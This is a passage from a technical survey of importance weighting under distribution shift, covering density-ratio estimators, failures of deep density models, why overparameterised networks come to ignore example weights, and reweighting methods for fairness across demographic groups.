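Tian reports an error bound for a simple estimator of the density ratio at x, which divides the share of deployment inputs within a small radius of x by the share of training inputs there. If the ratio changes gradually, the bound shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the sample size and d is the number of features. Halving the bound takes 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4 million times as much with 20.

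Stronger assumptions give better rates. Adil and Błasiok proved that if both populations belong to the same exponential family (a class that includes normal distributions), the number of samples needed by logistic regression, a common choice of classifier, grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. But their bound grows with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the error could take 256 times as much data. They also point out that the standard guarantee for kernel mean matching is no better than a guarantee for an unweighted method that learns to predict the outcome and averages its predictions over deployment inputs. Since kernel mean matching often does better in practice, its guarantee may be too pessimistic.

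### Densities depend on the coordinates

Suppose a feature x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that every point has density 1 and every inverse-density weight is equal. Now record the same feature as u = x². Squaring crowds the small values together and spreads the large ones out. The new density is the old one divided by the slope of the transformation, which is 2x:

| Original value x | Density of x | Density of x² | Inverse-density weight using x | Inverse-density weight using x² |
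|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.62 |

The data contain the same people and the same information, but the second person's weight is now more than three times the first's.

A density ratio does not change in this way. Both densities are divided by the same slope, which cancels:

[q(x)/2x] / [p(x)/2x] = q(x)/p(x)

The same holds for any smooth, invertible transformation of any number of features. For example, if the deployment density is 2x, the ratio is 0.5 at the first point and 1.62 at the second on either scale. These ratios are also the inverse-density weights in the last column of the table, so squaring x has changed the implicit target population to one in which large values of x are more common.

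Changing the coordinates of the inputs can change the weights without limit. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, note that under weak assumptions an invertible transformation can make any continuous distribution uniform. With one feature, replacing each value by its percentile does this and makes all inverse-density weights equal. They also show how to construct transformations that reverse the ranking of points by density. Their paper is about detecting unusual inputs, but the argument applies equally to weights, even when the density estimate is perfect.

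Inverse-density weights depend on how the inputs are represented, whereas exact density ratios can change only if the representation discards information. Estimated ratios depend on the representation to some extent, because the effect of a kernel's width or a classifier's form depends on the scale of the features. For categories such as skin types, density is the share of examples in each category, so the developer has no scale to choose but must still decide where to draw the boundaries between categories.

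### Deep density models and unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a density model may give high density to images unlike its training data, which should get low density. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so a typical SVHN image has about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of generative model behaved similarly. However, a flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher density than SVHN images.

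Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the result partly to variance, since the pixel values of house numbers vary less than those of CIFAR-10 images. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this by adding faint random noise to the house numbers. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but their estimated density fell below that of the CIFAR-10 images. Variance alone therefore cannot explain the result.

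Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed another cause. They found that flows learn the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in most images, rather than what the images show. Detection improved when they changed the network's design to make it learn more about content.

Lu and colleagues found that six kinds of network, including some not designed to estimate density, generally assigned higher densities to smooth, simple images than to cluttered ones, even within a single dataset. They measured simplicity by how small a JPEG file an image makes, and for four of the networks the rank correlation between density and simplicity was between 0.58 and 0.90. One network, DINOv2, did not follow the pattern on enlarged CIFAR-10 images but did on sharper photographs.

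The pattern largely held when the researchers retrained three of the networks on only the 10% of images with the lowest density, which were the most complex. When they trained each network on a single complex image, two still ranked new images almost as they had after full training, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96, but the third network's correlation fell to 0.13. Densities from such models may therefore be a poor guide to which images are rare in the training set, and weighting by their inverse would tend to favour complex images, whether or not they are common. Lu and colleagues regard the cause of the pattern as an open problem.

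Part of the effect would occur even with a perfect model. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extend an earlier analysis based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Let P be the training distribution and Q an unfamiliar one. The average log density under P is higher for inputs from Q than for inputs from P whenever

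entropy(P) − entropy(Q) > KL(Q‖P)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose every feature is standard normal in P, and normal with the same mean but half the spread in Q. The unfamiliar inputs then have the higher log density by 0.375 per feature on average. With 10 features, this makes their density about 40 times as high; with 3,072, about 10⁵⁰⁰ times.

The problem should therefore be milder in data with fewer features, as Kim and colleagues found. They used a flow to detect anomalies in 47 tabular datasets and compared it with 13 other methods. They counted a failure if most of the other methods beat the flow by a clear margin, and found none. The flow had the best average AUC, 0.86, and did worse than guessing on only one dataset, which was hard for most of the other methods too.

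Flows also did comparatively well on *embeddings*, the compact representations that a pretrained network computes from images or text. The flow beat all six deep-learning competitors on nine of ten such datasets, though its AUC was sometimes poor, such as 0.58 for embeddings of house numbers. Kim and colleagues attribute the better results on tables and embeddings to weaker correlations between features as well as lower dimension. Reducing the dimension of images was not enough on its own. When they cut a set of image features from 1,024 to 30, the AUC for telling familiar photographs from house numbers rose from 0.08 to 0.35, still worse than guessing.

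Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects the ordering without retraining the flow, by distorting inputs more strongly the less they resemble a stored set of familiar examples. The correction works even if the flow receives only noise in place of the image. This suggests that the correction comes mostly from the measure of resemblance, so a developer might get equally good results by basing weights on that measure directly.

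### Very large ratios

Many ratio estimators can produce only functions with an upper limit, so they cannot reproduce an unbounded ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* handles such cases in three steps. The first estimates the relative ratio introduced earlier, which cannot exceed 1/α. The second caps that estimate, and the third converts it back into an ordinary ratio:

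w = (1 − α)·φ / (1 − α·φ)

where φ is the capped relative ratio. The cap rises with the sample size, so in the limit the method recovers the full ratio. The paper proves near-optimal error rates for regression with these weights, provided that some moment of the ratio above the second is finite and the developer has enough unlabelled data.

The last step, converting the relative ratio to a weight, is sensitive to small estimation errors in finite samples. With α = 0.5, a relative ratio of 1.96 converts to a weight of 49 and one of 1.98 to a weight of 99. The method can in principle estimate very large ratios, but it does not reduce the loss of precision that large weights cause in training.

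### Accuracy for groups instead of single inputs

Estimating the ratio accurately at every single input can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights*, ask for less: weights that are right on average over each of a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. For each group C, they require

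q(C)/p(C) ≤ average of ŵ over deployment members of C ≤ average of w over deployment members of C

The lower limit ensures that a group that is more common in deployment gets correspondingly high weights, and the upper limit prevents exaggeration.

An estimator can match each group's total weight and still be badly wrong about the group's deployment members. Suppose a group has two kinds of member, equally common in the training data, with true weights of 1 and 9. The group's true average weight is 5 over its training members and 8.2 over its deployment members, nine-tenths of whom are of the second kind. An estimator's average over the deployment members should fall between these two values. An estimator that gives every member a weight of 5 meets this requirement. One that swaps the two weights has the same total over the training data, but its average over the deployment members is only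 1.8. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a common form of KLIEP can violate these limits even with unlimited data, although it matches every group's total weight.

One algorithm divides the inputs into cells and gives every example in a cell the same weight, which is the cell's share of the deployment population divided by its share of the training population. It looks for cells in which each group from a given collection makes up nearly the same share of both populations. The guarantee allows more error for groups that make up a smaller share of the deployment population, and these are often the groups that weighting is supposed to help.

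### Choosing which features count

A developer can also reduce the problem by comparing the populations on a few chosen features. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) has users write *slicing functions*, which are yes-or-no rules that describe how the populations may differ. For film reviews, a rule might check whether the text contains the word "not". The system then estimates the density ratio from the answers alone, adjusting for rules that are noisy or correlated.

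A feature that has no effect on a model's errors can still make density ratios useless. If the feature lies between 0 and 1 in training but between −1 and 0 in deployment, a ratio computed from all the features is zero for every training example, because no such example could occur in deployment. Leaving the irrelevant feature out of the ratio solves the problem.

Chen and colleagues used the weights to predict a trained model's accuracy on a new population, not to train one. Their predictions were up to three times as accurate as those of standard weighting when the slices captured the whole shift, and up to twice as accurate when the slices were noisy and incomplete.

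*Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling* (Hauptmann and Kramer, 2026) weights features automatically. It builds on an algorithm that repeatedly deletes the least representative examples until a classifier can no longer distinguish the sample from a representative one. A few strongly biased features can make that algorithm delete much of the data. The new version measures each feature's importance to the classifier, I, and gives the feature a weight proportional to exp(−I/t). Lowering the setting t reduces the influence of the most biased features.

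They applied it to a study of voting behaviour in a German university city, using a national survey as the representative sample. Lowering t reduced the number of deleted participants from 501 to 143. The measured distance between the two samples also fell, from 0.153 to 0.032, but the distance was calculated with the same feature weights, so part of the improvement came from ignoring the features that differed most. At the lowest setting, sex received nearly all the weight.

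Hauptmann and Kramer also compared six methods on eight tabular datasets after removing 90% of the positive cases from the training data. Training without weights had the best average rank by AUC, at 1.44. The original deletion algorithm came second at 1.88, followed by the two feature-weighted versions at 3.94 and 4.81, and kernel mean matching at 5.06. The differences in AUC were mostly small, and the test put methods that use only inputs at a disadvantage because the researchers had created the bias by selecting on the outcome. On every dataset, a model trained on unbiased data did better than all six.

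## Why do neural networks often end up ignoring the weights?

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit every example, and a weight then only multiplies a loss that is already close to zero. After long training, the classifier is therefore much the same with or without weights. Weights have a lasting effect if something stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly, such as a short training run or a strong penalty on large parameters.

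### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and recorded the share of test images each network labelled as dogs.

Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs labelled more images as dogs. The difference shrank as training went on, until the weights had no clear relation to the labels. The networks also largely agreed on individual images: on average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Networks with identical weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine random starts, which removes some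 noise, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

The same thing happened when they trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. But with the most extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually train BERT on a new task for only three or four epochs, so weights could still affect its predictions in runs that short.

Byrd and Lipton also tested three common training techniques:

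- *L2 regularisation* penalises the squared size of the parameters. It preserved some of the weights' effect.
- *Batch normalisation* rescales the signals between a network's layers. In a ResNet that used it, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, and without it the effect faded. The researchers could not fully explain this.
- *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training. The effect of the weights faded as before.

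Deleting images of one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect on the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it.

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment and found that the effect of the weights had faded by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again preserved part of the effect when the classes were balanced, but made no difference when one class had many more images than the other.

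In both studies, these weights depended on the class, not on input density. Vo also tested covariate shift by having networks tell animals from vehicles while the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, changed between training and testing. Test accuracy was about 50.3% with or without weights, and even without any shift. Animals and vehicles are normally easy to tell apart, so the set-up was probably faulty, and the result is weak evidence about how weights behave under covariate shift.

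### How growing margins cancel the weights

A classifier's *margin* m on a training example is its score in favour of the correct class, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The log loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when the margin is large. For a weight of 10,

10 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln 10))

An example with weight 10 therefore affects training as much as an example with weight 1 whose margin is smaller by ln 10, or about 2.3. The weights then lose their influence in four steps:

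1. The network separates the training data, so every margin is positive.
2. Scaling up all the scores now lowers the loss on every example, so training keeps increasing the margins without limit.
3. The heavier examples gain a lead of about 2.3. At that point their extra margin offsets their extra weight, and the lead stops growing.
4. The position of the decision boundary depends on the relative sizes of the margins. As they all grow, a fixed lead of 2.3 becomes negligible.

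Suppose a model with score ax + b is trained on two examples, a positive one at x = 1 with weight 10 and a negative one at x = −1 with weight 1, and a and b start at zero. If each example's loss before weighting is e^(−m), where m is its margin, and the training steps are very small, the positive example's margin is ln(1 + 20t) and the negative example's is ln(1 + 2t), where t is the step size times the number of steps. Without weights, the boundary would always be at x = 0.

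| Training time t | Margin, weight 10 | Margin, weight 1 | Lead | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.72 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | −0.47 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 2.3 | −0.18 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 2.3 | −0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 14.5 | 2.3 | −0.07 |

At first the weight pushes the boundary far from the heavier example, but the boundary then drifts back towards the middle, more and more slowly.

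With many examples, a linear classifier approaches the *max-margin* boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The positions of those nearest examples determine the boundary, and extra copies of them don't move it. This explains why deleting images had a lasting effect, since deletion can remove the examples that determine the boundary. It also suggests that the effect of drawing scarce examples more often, as a debiasing autoencoder does with rare faces, could fade like the effect of weighting.

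### Proofs for linear models and wide networks

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that this happens for any fixed weights between 1/M and M, for some limit M. Their result therefore covers density weights as well as class weights, but not weights of exactly zero, which delete examples. For a linear classifier on separable data, the gap between its direction after t steps and the max-margin direction is at most a constant times

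(log n + KL(p\*‖w) + M) / (γ\* · log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ\* is the largest achievable margin, w is the list of weights scaled to sum to 1, and p\* describes how much each example helps determine the max-margin boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training approaches the boundary but not which boundary it approaches. Training is fastest when the weights emphasise examples close to the boundary. The bound is proportional to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

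Xu and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of nonlinear networks, the smallest margin, relative to the size of the parameters, approaches its maximum however the training examples are weighted, provided that any penalty on the parameters is very weak. Networks trained with different weights may still make different predictions. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), which studies networks that choose treatments for patients, notes that several classifiers may share the maximum margin, and that the weights may then influence which one training reaches.

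*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training, assuming they settle at values above zero. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. The extended result covers most forms of *distributionally robust optimisation*, which keeps shifting weight towards the examples or groups with the highest loss.

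They also showed that weights can lose their effect under squared loss, where margins do not grow without limit. Each training step changes the parameters of a linear model by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If there are more parameters than examples, and no input is a linear combination of the others, only one such sum fits every example exactly. All weightings that reach zero training error therefore end at the same parameters. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, and the weights' effect on their predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows.

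In a small demonstration, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training, training with fixed example weights and a distributionally robust method all converged to the same parameters. Their proofs assume long training and either a linear model or a very wide network, so ordinary networks may behave differently.

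### Noisy data and small models

The effect of the weights depends on whether the model can separate the training examples, not on whether the true classes are separable. Byrd and Lipton tested overlapping classes by flipping 5% of the training labels. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

Small models often cannot separate the training data by class. Vo trained logistic regression and a small network on two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line can separate. After 10,000 epochs, the logistic regression's boundary still depended on the weights, while the network's did not. Xu and colleagues proved that when a linear model can separate only part of the data, the familiar case of a misspecified model, the weights still determine how it fits the rest.

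### Early stopping and regularisation

Weights can help a network learn about scarce examples sooner. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare ones by step 150, but did not distinguish the rare digits from each other until step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70. These results are for the training images.

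One explanation for why networks learn to tell common classes apart before rare ones comes from a simplified model that learns stronger patterns in the labels sooner. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the model takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency make the two times equal. The final fit is the same with or without these weights, so they help only if training stops early.

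Regularisation preserves the weights' effect by stopping the margins from growing. In the two-example model, adding a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) makes the boundary settle at −0.20 if λ is 0.01 and at −0.44 if λ is 1. The weight is 10 in both cases, so its effect depends on λ, which has nothing to do with the deployment population. Byrd and Lipton raised this objection to L2 regularisation and asked whether there is any principled way to choose the penalty or the stopping time.

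A penalty strong enough to preserve the weights' effect also makes the network fit its training data worse. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network with squared loss still reaches a training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most about √ε. They also cite benchmarks in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve performance on real tasks, even with early stopping.

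Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) uses a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. A weight then creates a fixed ratio between margins instead of a fixed difference, so its effect does not fade as the margins grow. With a loss of 1/m, the boundary in the two-example model would settle at −0.37. In networks trained to fit every example, this loss combined with weights gave significantly higher accuracy than the usual log loss on two image datasets with classes of unequal size. Early stopping improved the accuracy of both.

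### Retraining only the last layer

A developer can also train a network normally and then refit only its last layer with weights, using new examples. With relatively few parameters to adjust, the last layer often cannot separate these examples, so the weights still matter. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for a rare class under squared loss, assuming that both classes are normally distributed with equal spread. If the rare class has share π of the examples, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

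(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight, and the second increases it when examples are few. With a 10% class and 512 features, the inverse-frequency weight is 9, but the formula gives 11.8 for 10,000 examples and 17.4 for 5,000. With 2,500 examples, δ exceeds 2π and no finite weight equalises the error rates. In tests on photographs of faces and vehicles, smaller samples also needed larger weights. Holstege and colleagues found that weights should be weaker when data is scarce, but they were minimising average error in deployment, whereas this formula minimises the error of the class with the higher error rate.

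Leaving the weights out until this last step may also give better features. Kang and colleagues found that their image classifiers did best when they trained the whole network without resampling and then rebalanced only the last layer. To explain this, Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, studied a toy model with two classes of normally distributed inputs, where the feature to learn is the direction from one class centre to the other. If both classes have the same spread and the decision boundary lies midway between them, training without weights finds this direction most accurately, however unequal the class sizes.

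The result comes from a non-rigorous method borrowed from physics, but simulations matched it closely. The result doesn't hold if the spreads differ. When they differed in the examples with a midway boundary, the best weights favoured the more compact class, which was at least as common as the other. Obuchi and Tanaka argue that trained networks may come close to equal spreads, because long training tends to pull each class's features towards a single point.

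### Boosting an existing model

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, propose keeping the existing model and adding corrections to it. They weight examples from the training population so that the features and the model's predictions match those in deployment, while keeping the weights as even as possible. They then use *boosting*, which adds small models one at a time, each fitted to reduce the remaining weighted loss. This step uses examples that the original model did not train on, so the model still makes errors on them that the weights can influence.

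The researchers tested this on 292 covariate shifts in tabular data, using ensembles of decision trees. Training a new model from scratch on the weighted data reduced performance in deployment by 51% to 65%, depending on how severe the shift was. The weights clearly affected these models, but made them worse. Boosting the existing model improved performance by 11% to 24%, but boosting with equal weights did almost as well, at 9% to 24%. Most of the gain therefore came from the additional training rather than the weights.

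The weights mattered much more when the model was linear. Boosting with them improved performance by 25% to 57%, while boosting with equal weights improved it by at most 4%. Amoukou and colleagues did not test neural networks. The effect of the weights could fade again if the added corrections were flexible enough to fit every new example.

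## Does extra weight on sparse regions make accuracy more even across groups?

Extra weight on sparse regions can make accuracy more even across groups if the groups a model performs poorly on lie in those regions and the examples there are reliable. The clearest gain comes from face detection, where the extra weight narrowed the accuracy differences between four groups with almost no loss of accuracy for the group the model performed best on. On tabular data, giving more weight to people from rare groups has had mixed results, and weights based on each example's loss have sometimes worked better.

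### The debiasing autoencoder

*Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019) describes a face detector whose training procedure estimates which faces are rare and trains on them more often. The method needs no labels for skin tone or sex.

The detector builds on a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called *latent variables*, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the image from them. Because the list is short, the encoder has to keep the features that account for most of the differences between images. When the researchers changed one latent variable at a time and decoded the result, the face's skin tone, sex, hair or head direction changed.

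In the debiasing version, the encoder has an extra output that classifies the image as showing a face or not. Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification error, the reconstruction error, and a penalty that keeps the latent variables close to a standard normal distribution. Images without faces affect only the classification error, because the aim is to balance the kinds of face, not the kinds of background.

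Each epoch then has four steps:

1. The encoder computes the latent variables of every training face.
2. A separate histogram for each latent variable records how common each range of values is.
3. Each face x gets a sampling probability proportional to Πᵢ 1/(Qᵢ(x) + α), where Qᵢ(x) is the frequency of its value in the i-th histogram and α is a positive constant.
4. The network trains on batches drawn with these probabilities.

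The constant α limits how strongly the method favours rare faces. Suppose there is one latent variable, and two faces have values with frequencies of 0.5 and 0.01. At α = 0.1, the rarer face is 0.6/0.11 = 5.5 times as likely to enter a batch. At α = 0.001, it is 0.501/0.011 = 45.5 times as likely. With a very large α, both faces are almost equally likely to enter, as in ordinary training.

The ratios multiply across variables, so they can become extreme. With 100 latent variables, a face whose factor is 10% higher than another's in each variable is almost 14,000 times as likely to enter a batch. Amini and colleagues show one ordinary batch, whose images have an average sampling probability of 0.0000076, and one weighted batch, whose average is 0.000103. The effective sample size is one divided by the average probability in weighted batches. If this weighted batch is typical, the roughly 160,000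 training faces gave about as much precision as 10,000 equally weighted ones.

### A test on 1,270 faces

Amini and colleagues trained the detector on 200,000 photographs of celebrities and 200,000 images without faces, keeping a fifth of them for validation. They tested it on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which has 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, balanced by sex and skin tone. The table shows the results for darker-skinned men, darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. The second column gives the ratio for the two faces in the example above.

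| α | Sampling ratio in the example | Mean accuracy of the four groups | Variance across groups | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 95.13% | 28.84 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 95.84% | 25.43 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 9.2 | 96.47% | 18.08 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 25.5 | 97.13% | 9.49 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 45.5 | 97.36% | 9.43 | 3.1 |

Accuracy rose significantly for darker-skinned men and stayed nearly constant for lighter-skinned men, who had the highest accuracy throughout. Darker-skinned men never caught up, which the researchers attributed to the small number of such faces in the training data.

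The unweighted detector had no decoder, so part of its disadvantage could come from not having learned to reconstruct faces. But all four weighted versions had a decoder, and their variance in accuracy across groups still fell from 25.43 to 9.43 as α decreased, so the sampling itself seems to have reduced the variance.

Every photograph in the test contained a face. Amini and colleagues ran the detector on many patches of each photograph and counted a success if it reported a face in any patch, even one that showed only background. A detector that reported faces more readily everywhere would therefore score higher, and the results don't show how many false alarms the weighting caused.

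The method also gives extra weight to features that have little to do with disadvantaged groups. The ten faces with the highest sampling probabilities had features such as headwear, glasses, a tilted gaze, shadows and darker skin. The ten with the lowest had similar skin tone and hair colour and a forward gaze. The benchmark photographs have consistent poses and lighting, so the results would not show any benefit for tilted or shadowed faces.

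Separate histograms also miss rare combinations of common features. Suppose a training set consists of 45% lighter-skinned women, 45% darker-skinned men, 5% darker-skinned women and 5% lighter-skinned men. If one latent variable records sex and another records skin tone, both histograms are split evenly. Every example then gets the same sampling probability, even though the first two groups are each nine times as common as the last two. A joint histogram would show the imbalance but is impractical with many variables.

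### Later uses of the autoencoder

Others have reused the method to detect faces (*De-biasing facial detection system using VAE*, 2022) and to classify them as male or female (*Dataset Bias Mitigation Through Analysis of CNN Training Scores*, 2021). In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition*, Amigo Galán, Rivas Perea and Marks (2023) applied it to about 32,900 grey-scale photographs of faces showing eight emotions. They trained an ordinary network and a debiasing one ten times each, holding back a different tenth of the images for testing each time.

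| Emotion | Images | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, debiasing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 9,049 | 75% | 67% |
| Sadness | 5,403 | 33% | 37% |
| Neutrality | 5,072 | 41% | 34% |
| Anger | 4,725 | 36% | 39% |
| Surprise | 4,226 | 62% | 61% |
| Fear | 3,454 | 17% | 25% |
| Disgust | 795 | 22% | 34% |
| Contempt | 130 | 0% | 7% |

Balanced accuracy, which counts every emotion equally, rose from 35.6% to 38.0%, while the share of all images classified correctly fell from 47.8% to 46.7%. The most common category lost accuracy, unlike in the face detection test. Each test set had only 13 images of contempt, so the gain for that emotion amounts to about one image per run.

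Scarcity explains only part of the differences in accuracy between emotions. The ordinary network recognised surprise far more often than fear, although the two had similar numbers of images. Amigo Galán and colleagues suggest that an open mouth and wide eyes make surprise easier to classify.

The groups in this experiment are the emotions that the network predicts, so the result provides little evidence about fairness between kinds of people. The training images had emotion labels, so the researchers could have weighted each emotion directly by its rarity. They mention this option but compare the autoencoder only with unweighted training.

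### Density from a score model

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced Tabular Data*, find sparse regions without histograms. Their method uses the *score*, which is the gradient of the log density:

s(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x)

The score is a vector that points in the direction in which density rises fastest. A neural network can learn it by removing noise from examples, without computing the density. The method compares the score at each example with the scores of its neighbours and uses their similarity to estimate density. It then gives more weight to examples in regions that appear underrepresented.

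A standard normal distribution shows why the similarity between neighbours' scores is related to density. Its score is −x, which always points towards the peak at zero. Neighbours at −0.1 and 0.1, on either side of the peak, therefore have scores that point in opposite directions, while neighbours at 2.9 and 3.1, in the sparse tail, have scores that point the same way. The relationship is less simple when the data form several clusters, because scores also point in opposite directions on either side of the sparse valley between two clusters.

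Tong and colleagues model inputs and outcomes together, so an example can count as rare because of its outcome. They report that the method improved performance on various tabular datasets under distribution shift. That gain could go mainly to people the model already served well, so it does not by itself mean smaller gaps between groups.

### When a minority lies in a dense region

Inverse-density weights reduce a minority's influence if its members resemble one another closely enough. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the training data but occupies 5% of the input space, while the majority spreads evenly over the other 95%. The minority's density is 0.10/0.05 = 2, and the majority's is 0.90/0.95 = 0.95. The inverse-density weights are 0.5 for the minority and 1.06 for the majority, so the minority's share of the total weight falls from 10% to 5%.

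In general, these weights give each group a share of influence equal to its share of the input space. They help a group only if its share of the space exceeds its share of the data. In a collection of skin images, photographs of dark skin might not meet this condition if they all came from one clinic, with the same camera and lighting, while those of light skin came from dozens of clinics. Because density depends on the features and their scale, a different representation could reverse the result.

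A developer who knows everyone's group can avoid this problem by weighting each person by one over their group's share of the training data. These are inverse-density weights with group membership as the only feature. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) tested them on three datasets: Adult (predicting income), LSAC (law school admission) and COMPAS (reoffending). The table shows AUC within the worst-served group and within the smallest group, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the paper's own method, which uses no group labels.

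| Dataset and group | No weights | Inverse group frequency | Adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, worst-served | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.881 |
| Adult, smallest | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.942 |
| LSAC, worst-served | 0.790 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| LSAC, smallest | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS, worst-served | 0.674 | 0.679 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, smallest | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.785 |

Inverse-frequency weights helped a little on Adult, but on LSAC and COMPAS they lowered AUC for the smallest group, which gets the largest weight. This may be because large weights reduce precision. Without weights, the smallest group was not the worst served on any of the three datasets, and on LSAC and COMPAS its AUC was above the average over all groups.

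Lahoti and colleagues also varied the proportion of women in the Adult training data while keeping its size fixed. Under ordinary training, AUC for women fell as their share rose. To reach the higher shares, the researchers had to repeat some women's records and delete men's, so the training set contained less information overall. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) likewise found in experiments that sampling groups equally does not necessarily improve fairness over ordinary sampling.

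### Weights based on loss

Loss-based methods give more weight to examples the model currently gets wrong, whether they lie in sparse or dense regions. They can therefore help a poorly served minority in a dense region, and they need no group labels. Tong and colleagues object that such methods give more weight to misclassified examples without balancing the mix of inputs.

The adversarial method of Lahoti and colleagues trains two models in alternation. The first learns the task, and the second, the adversary, learns a function f of the features and the outcome that is high where the first model's losses are high. The weight of example i is

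wᵢ = 1 + n · fᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ

where n is the number of examples. The weights average 2, and none falls below 1, so every example continues to count.

The method improved AUC for the worst-served group on Adult and LSAC but lowered it on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the COMPAS labels are too noisy and that its groups are too hard to identify from the other data. A linear model predicted race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These figures overstate the difference between the datasets if one race makes up most of a dataset, because always guessing that race would score well. The conference's meta-review said that a clear explanation of the COMPAS result was critically important.

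Some of the gain on Adult may have come from balancing outcomes instead of groups. Only 23% of the people in that dataset have high incomes, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those the model already classified correctly.

Training on an example with a high loss does not always help. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore weights examples by their gradients, which give the direction in which each example would change the model. The method averages the gradients of the *k* examples with the highest losses, where *k* is the number of people in the smallest group. Each example gets a weight proportional to the inner product of its gradient with this average, or zero if the product is negative. An example with a low loss can get a high weight if training on it would also reduce the loss on the high-loss examples.

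This requires knowing the smallest group's share of the population, but not which group each person belongs to. Li and colleagues show how to estimate the share from deliberately noisy answers. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and answer "female" or "male" according to the second flip. If 40% answer "female", the true share is about 2 × 0.40 − 0.5 = 30%, and no single answer reveals a person's sex.

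The gradient method had higher worst-group accuracy than three loss-based methods on all four datasets tested:

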